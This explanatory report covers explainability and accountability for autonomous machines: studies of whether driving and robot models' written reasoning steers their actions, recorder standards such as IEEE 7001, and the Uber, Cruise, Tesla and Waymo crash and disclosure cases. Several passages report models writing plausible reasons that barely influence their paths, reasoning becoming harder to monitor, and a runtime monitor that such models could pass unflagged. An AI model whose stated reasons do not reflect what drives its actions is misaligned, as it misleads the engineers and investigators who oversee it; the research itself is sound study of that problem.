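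Rudin's proposal is hardest to apply to raw images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Her group has built networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, so the rust detector might match a patch to the rust on a particular training drum. A person can check that match by eye, but a network still calculates what counts as similar. Her argument is therefore weaker for the rust detector and strongest for decisions such as whether to enter an aisle, where the inputs are a dose rate, a battery level and a few other quantities with clear meanings.

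### Models that write before they act

Some newer models appear to avoid the choice between opaque networks and simple rules by generating explanations in words. A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model takes in images and text and outputs movements. Several recent ones write out their reasoning before producing a path, for example "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), a robot model, first writes a description of how the scene should change and the movements that should cause that change. It then compresses its internal state at the end of the text into a list of numbers, and the reasoning reaches the later stages only through this list. The list may also contain information from the images that is not in the text.

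A driving model may write its reasons before it chooses a path and still not use them to choose it. It can learn both to write sensible reasons and to drive well from the same images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, edited the text each model had written, and had the model produce a new path. In one test, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

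A path may shift after any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For comparison, they also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
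|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to removal of the text than to a change in the decision it contained. Changing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but even its largest response was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

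Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. That conclusion depends partly on comparing the effect of changing the reasoning with the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a drastic change. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, a difference that could put a car in the wrong lane.

They also compared the direction each model stated with the side on which its unedited path ended. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they seem. If the researchers measured the side from the car's initial heading, a small nudge to the left in a right-hand bend would count as a contradiction because the path would still end on the right.

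Together, the two tests show why agreement between words and actions is poor evidence of faithfulness. AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its statements, yet changing the statements had little effect on the path. The two probably agree because both follow from the same images and driving instructions. The statements could therefore help a passenger predict a turn but mislead an engineer who wanted to know what caused it.

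In a third test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had cited in its reasoning, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always follow that reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated action changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

### When the words do steer the movement

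Other experiments also differ on how much the text matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and found that its path did not change, but tested this on only one scene. Manalu and colleagues used hundreds of scenes, so their study is better evidence that the text has some effect on this model. *CausalDriveBench* also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation between how well they answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately they predicted the car's path (r = −0.1). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

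By contrast, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that when a model must write out its reasoning before acting, that reasoning strongly influences its decision. This can make stronger models perform worse, because their actions then depend on the text as well as on what the cameras show.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions that named the wrong object. Replacing its reasoning with the text it would have generated for the right instruction raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, although the rate remained 38 points below that with a correct instruction. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people's corrections to a robot's reasoning raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

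The arm may differ from driving in how much information the text adds. The arm's ten tasks all took place in the same scene, so the camera could not show which one the operator wanted. A driving model can usually see most of what it needs on the road, so the text may add little. If so, an operator could correct the inspection robot by changing "inspect drum 12" to "inspect drum 14", but should be less confident that editing "the aisle is clear" would make it stop.

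Developers can train models to use their reasoning more. *ARC* (2026) trains a robot model on text that links the current situation, the intended effect and the next action. The part of the network that chooses movements then attends much more to the text. This is weaker evidence that the model uses its reasoning than showing that an edit to the text changes the movement, because a network can attend to words without depending on them.

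*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) presents Pinocchio, a driving model trained with rewards for agreement between its reasoning and its actions. It was the most consistent of the models compared, but the training reduced path accuracy by about 5%. The models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit their actions, so a developer who selects for accuracy alone may get worse explanations. Written reasoning also does not necessarily become easier to check as models improve. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

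A car could also check its stated reasoning while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a runtime monitor that compares this reasoning with the planned path. The comparison is difficult because the reasoning refers to things in the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the path is only a list of positions. The monitor has to locate the cyclist and determine what path would count as yielding. It could catch cases where the reasoning describes a move to the left but the planned path goes right, as often happened with Alpamayo-1.5. It would not flag AutoVLA, whose reasoning usually matches its path but has little influence on it.

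## Recording decisions and disclosing them to investigators

After an accident, investigators can test an explanation only against what the machine stored at the time. Suppose the inspection robot enters aisle 7, its motor fails where the dose rate is 12 millisieverts per hour, and a worker has to go in and fetch it. Investigators cannot tell from the robot's position and the dose rate alone whether it entered the aisle because of a faulty detector, a badly written rule or an operator's override.

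To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs several kinds of data from the moment of the decision.

| Stored data | Example at aisle 7 | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Readings of 7, 9 and 12, with times | Whether the software used the readings correctly |
| Beliefs and confidence | "Dose is low", 80% | Whether the readings justified the belief |
| Options considered | Enter, measure again, turn back | Whether a safer option was available |
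| Choice and reason | Enter, because the average of 9.3 is below 10 | Whether the rule matches the requirement |
| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, dose limit 10 | Which program to use in a replay |
| Human interventions | None since 09:14 | Who was in control |

The log must include the software version, which is easy to forget. If engineers have updated the robot since the accident, the new program may make a different decision from the same stored readings. If the planner uses random numbers, the log must also include the value that started the sequence.

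Storage limits what designers can keep. A camera that takes ten 200-kilobyte pictures a second fills about 7 gigabytes an hour, while a one-kilobyte decision entry every second takes less than 4 megabytes. Designers can therefore keep the decision log for years and overwrite the pictures unless an event triggers a save. In cars the trigger is usually a crash. The robot at aisle 7 hit nothing, so a recorder triggered only by impact would have lost the pictures. The recorder should also save pictures when a monitor intervenes, a person takes over or the robot stops unexpectedly.

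### Three kinds of recorder

The event data recorder in an ordinary car stores a few seconds of speed, braking and throttle data, along with the state of the seat belts and airbags. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, such recorders in driverless cars showed "only what went wrong, not why". For example, a recorder could show that a car was travelling at 45 mph and braked half a second before impact, but not what the driver or the software had detected.

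United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require a data storage system for automated driving. It records when someone switches the lane-keeping system on or off, when that system prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. This record helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not whether the system had detected a pedestrian.

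*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes a more informative device. Modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state. Of the three recorders, only this one could show that the inspection robot believed the dose was low. How much investigators can learn from it depends on the decision component. The internal state of a BDI agent includes named beliefs and plans, while that of a large neural network may be millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. The device also would not show why the operator chose a limit of 10 or skipped a calibration, so investigators need documents and interviews as well.

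### The levels of IEEE 7001

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that makes transparency something an assessor can check. The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, appeared on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. IEEE SA's summary of the final standard describes the last group as expert advisors in administrative actions or litigation.

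Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a system can score high for one group and low for another. Each level describes a property, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably has it. For the public, level 1 requires a robot to make clear that it is a machine. Certifiers need at least documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, and may need source code at higher levels. Lawyers might get a quality-management certificate at level 1 and complete audit trails at level 4.

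Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the draft's scales, worded for robots. For end users, level 1 is a manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?". The draft left level 5 undefined. These levels are not cumulative, so a maker may supply the simulation instead of the manual. The Explainer designed by Luckcuck and colleagues would use its stored beliefs and dry runs to provide levels 3 and 4.

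The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. The last column applies them to the robot in aisle 7.

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Only what witnesses saw |
| 1 | A device that captures and plays back the surroundings before and during the accident | The robot drove in with nobody nearby |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The readings were 7, 9 and 12, and no operator ordered the entry |
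| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry standard, with high-level decisions added | The robot chose "enter aisle 7" just after the third reading |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It entered because the average was below 10 |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | She can see the readings, rule and route together |

At level 3 the investigator knows that the robot chose to enter despite a reading of 12, but she has to guess why. The robot may have averaged the readings, rejected the last one as noise or used an old limit, and she needs level 4 to identify the cause.

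Winfield and colleagues also specify a fictional hospital cleaning robot and go no higher than level 3, because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. The inspection robot has few behaviours too, but it needs level 4 because different beliefs can lead it to take the same action. Level 4 takes little extra work with a BDI agent, but in many other robots it requires access to internal processes that the control software does not normally expose.

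### What a score does not show

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot could comply by providing only a suitable user manual. Winfield and colleagues consider a claim of compliance misleading on its own and want the scores for all groups stated. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the necessary levels, and expect safety-critical systems generally to need higher ones.

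It is also easier to check that a log contains reasons than that those reasons are true. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, but a driving model can write plausible reasons that have little influence on its path. Storing those reasons would appear to satisfy level 4. The standard's working group discussed the related problem that an explanation adds the system's own interpretation of events, which may introduce errors. Keeping both the reasons and the raw data is best for investigators, who can then compare the two. This comparison would still not expose a detector that reads 30 per cent low, because the robot's reasons would agree with the wrong readings. The shortened levels do not mention calibration records, software versions or rejected options, all of which the investigator of aisle 7 might need.

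According to Standard.no, the final standard is based on the principle that people should always be able to work out how and why a system acted as it did. For investigators, only levels 4 and 5 come close to meeting this principle.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the standard. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, which makes it easier to find but does not show that anyone has applied it. Both case studies in the 2021 paper, the hospital cleaner and a talking teddy bear, are fictional. Makers may have used the standard privately, but without published scores, nobody can compare their products or check whether a higher score helps investigators.

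### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the data from the whole trip, including a playback of what the sensors had detected. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

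| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or system action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
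| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

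The timeline also shows that the software held back braking for one second after it recognised the emergency. This gave it time to check the hazard or gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

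Investigators can also use such a record to work out what would have happened if the software had predicted her path. According to the NTSB, the Volvo was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from about 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres. The Volvo could therefore have stopped in time if it had begun braking about 2.3 seconds before the collision, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber produced that result itself, and a fix that works on one recorded accident may not prevent others.

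The sensor log shows that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the video only about 2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also found that visibility at the site was considerably better than the video suggests. An investigator with only the video might have concluded that nobody could have avoided hitting her.

Uber's log recorded sensor inputs, planned actions and much of the information behind those plans, so its contents came close to level 4 of IEEE 7001. But level 3 requires a standard data format, and the levels are cumulative. If Uber used its own format, the Volvo would have scored only 2, the same as the fictional teddy bear. Investigators learned far more here from the log's contents than from its format, though a common format helps them compare machines from different makers.

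Besides the software log, investigators had footage from a camera facing the operator, which showed her looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds two facts that no log of a single trip could have revealed: Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months, and Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies.

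### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had enough data to find out why the car moved after the crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for the company, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore carried out its planned response to a side collision, which was to pull out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was.

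Senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that employees had played a video of the crash at these meetings without mentioning the dragging. They wanted officials to learn about it from the video, but a poor internet connection may have prevented some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said its officials had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

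The California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to deceive. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

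Cruise's files already contained the information the regulators were missing, so a better recorder would not have helped. The regulators depended on what Cruise chose to show and write. A regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring the complete log within a fixed time after any injury. The machine could also send a sealed copy to an independent body, which would make later omissions easier to detect.

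### Tesla's redacted reports

Tesla files crash reports with NHTSA but keeps important parts of them from the public. Its Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) systems in private cars are classed as driver assistance, so a person must supervise them. A 2021 order requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which such a system was active within 30 seconds of impact.

Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, examined these reports for the news site Electrek. Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 crashes, or about 85% of the industry's reports. It asks NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Lambert found the description blacked out in 99.9% of Tesla's reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. (He also thinks Tesla's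 drivers use such systems for more miles than anyone else's, so the large number of crashes does not by itself show that its systems are worse.)

The remaining fields include the city, the month, the speed before the crash and the time, and Lambert used them to match reports to crashes in the local news. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of the matches. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them from behind. Both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and give the speed as zero, but the public version does not include the reason either car stopped. The software may have detected an obstacle that was not there, which would call for better perception, or stopped because the driver no longer responded, which would call for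 a safer fallback action.

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about its answers to a separate NHTSA audit, argues mainly that competitors could use the information to improve their own software and investigations. It adds that the company normally keeps such information private, that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand, and that vehicle identification numbers could reveal who was involved. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the material confidential "in perpetuity".

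The Washington Post sued NHTSA for details of the crashes. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla replied that competitors could use the data to judge how well each software version works, and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each system. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, April 2026) reports that a federal judge accepted that the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions were confidential, but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown releasing the operating-area data would cause harm. In September, Popa still found the operating-area field blacked out in both reports of stopped cars.

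The ruling leaves open whether publication would make roads safer, because the exemption for confidential business information does not weigh public benefit against commercial harm. The same crash counts for each version that could help a rival could also help a buyer decide whether to trust an update, or a researcher check whether it fixed a fault. The personal details are easier to deal with, because NHTSA can remove them and publish the rest.

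Tesla's defenders could reply that safety does not depend on publication, because the regulator sees the unredacted reports. NHTSA does learn a good deal from them. While investigating how FSD handles glare, fog and dust, it found that Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility on 28 June 2024, one day after the company reported a fatal crash from November 2023. An outsider could not have made this connection from a redacted report.

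However, outsiders cannot check whether the regulator has asked the right questions. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page either were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla had also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led it to under-report crashes. Relying on one agency is risky if it is understaffed or, as in the Cruise case, receives an incomplete account.

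Hardware Plus' *Tesla otonom sürüş verilerini paylaştı!* reports that Tesla lifted the redactions from the descriptions in 17 crash reports on its robotaxis in Austin, covering July 2025 to March 2026. In many of these crashes, another vehicle ran into a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote human operator was in control when the car hit a metal fence or construction barriers. Without the descriptions, a reader might have blamed the driving software for those two crashes.

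These descriptions are useful, but the company writes them, and Cruise's early reports show how much a written account can leave out. Investigators therefore also need the underlying logs. A reasonable minimum for public disclosure would be the description, the operating-area field and a code for the software version. The code would show whether crashes cluster in one version without revealing how the software works, although Tesla would still object to comparisons between versions.

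The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on 18 November that an ongoing investigation had identified three more fatal crashes from the redacted records. NHTSA had also sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, a robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel or pedals, including how Tesla had established that the vehicle met federal safety standards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answer contained no information. *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* (UA.News) explains that NHTSA's chief counsel can grant Tesla's request for confidentiality or require it to publish a version of the answer. The only substantial public document at the time was a 30-page guide for emergency crews.

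## What testing and operating records can show

Investigators can use a crash log to learn why a machine did harm in a particular case, but they need counts of crashes and miles driven to learn how often such machines do harm. On one view, these counts matter far more than the reasons, and nobody should keep a system off the road because its decisions are hard to explain if it demonstrably injures fewer people than the alternative.

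### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine rightly accepts treatments because careful trials show they work, and that AI systems should be held to the same standard. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed an obvious way to protect people after a heart attack, until a trial that began in 1987 found more deaths among the patients who took them.

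Suppose a fleet of cars would injure 100 people a year with an opaque planner and 150 with one that engineers can fully explain. Insisting on transparency would then result in 50 more injuries a year, and a clear explanation of the decision would probably be little comfort to the people injured.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) answers the charge that a preference for interpretable medical systems is a "lethal prejudice", partly by arguing that a system's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. This argument is less relevant to a driverless car, because nobody interprets the output before the car acts. But the car also lacks the safeguard that a doctor provides. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case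 against autonomous black boxes, though not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Much depends on what "demonstrably" means. A car's software has usually changed since it was tested, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same drug that was used in the trial.

### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

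(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To be 95% confident that the inspection robot makes an unsafe entry on fewer than one attempt in 1,000, its operator needs about 3,000 attempts without one. She also needs a second dose detector to tell her that there were none. (The intervals given earlier for the robot are two-sided, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.)

Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to driverless cars in their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the 3 would become 4.7 and the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%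 takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

The shortest of these distances is now achievable, though all of them looked hopeless in 2016. The driverless taxi company Waymo added about 50 million miles to its record from April through June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 44 years.

The calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system. If a company replaces its software after eleven weeks, a fleet of Waymo's size will have driven about 42 million miles with the old version. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper bound would be about 7 deaths per 100 million miles, more than six times the human rate of 1.09. The company can argue that most of the old evidence still counts because the update changed only a small part of the software. It may well be right, but its argument depends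 on how the system works inside, and the outcomes view was supposed to make such arguments unnecessary.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes involving the company's cars, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

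| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury at an intersection | 406 | 16 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92 | 6 | 93% | 85–97% |

Waymo and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* give the percentages and differences used to calculate the approximate counts. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human figure. Injury crashes also fell by 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

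The human figure is the most open to dispute. Waymo calculated it from police reports and mileage in its service areas, then adjusted it for where its cars drive and on what kinds of road. According to Clubic, the company applies a 32% correction because people do not report every minor injury crash, whereas Waymo has to report its own. If the correction means that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%. The human figure would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the difference.

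The result has also been fairly stable as the miles accumulated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. A later comparison over 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

### An independent check

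Waymo calculated its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes itself, though Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the company publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas.

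Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles qualified. Counting only those that qualified, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, since it would have been about 37% if they had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes reportable. The injury figure probably depends on it less, because people are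 more likely to report a crash in which somebody was hurt.

The results also varied by city. Phoenix had the largest reduction, with a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers, and Los Angeles came close with 71%. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% above the human one, although that figure comes from a small sample. Someone who knew only the overall figure would expect a better result for Austin than the study found.

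Some critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this objection. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. The age and equipment of human-driven cars therefore explain little of the gap.

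Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports.

### What the miles have settled

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of a few American cities. They do not establish how the two compare on other outcomes.

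Deaths are the most important outcome to measure. Even if no crash had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, the bottom of the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for American drivers since 2014. One death would raise the bound to about 1.75. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes rural roads and freeways. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

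The comparison also excludes freeways, which Waymo's cars have begun to use. Auto.cz adds that it hardly ever snows in the service areas and that the method cannot allow for every difference, such as the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The figures don't cover other companies either. The IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which companies are not required to report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. This works for every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

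### School buses

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Media reports prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

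NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way. The feature had been harmless with the old predictions, so engineers who tested only what they had changed could have missed the fault.

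Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, though not always for the same reason. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

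In November 2026 NHTSA began another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

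### Construction zones and a flooded road

Two further recalls followed in 2026. On one day in April, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on the freeway. Another had done the same eight days earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy had to correct both how the software weighs dangers and how it perceives construction zones. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one.

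The other recall, of 3,791 vehicles, followed a single event. An empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo temporarily kept its cars away from places and weather where they were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road, narrowing their operational design domain until engineers could change the software.

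### How a good average can hide a repeated fault

None of this contradicts the table of injury crashes. The school-bus violations aren't in the table because they caused no collisions, and the construction zones were on freeways, which the table excludes. If one in 1,000 school-bus violations injured a child, 100 violations would add an expected 0.1 injury crashes to a total of about 185. That change would be too small to notice in the average, but a school district would still have good reason to object to the violations.

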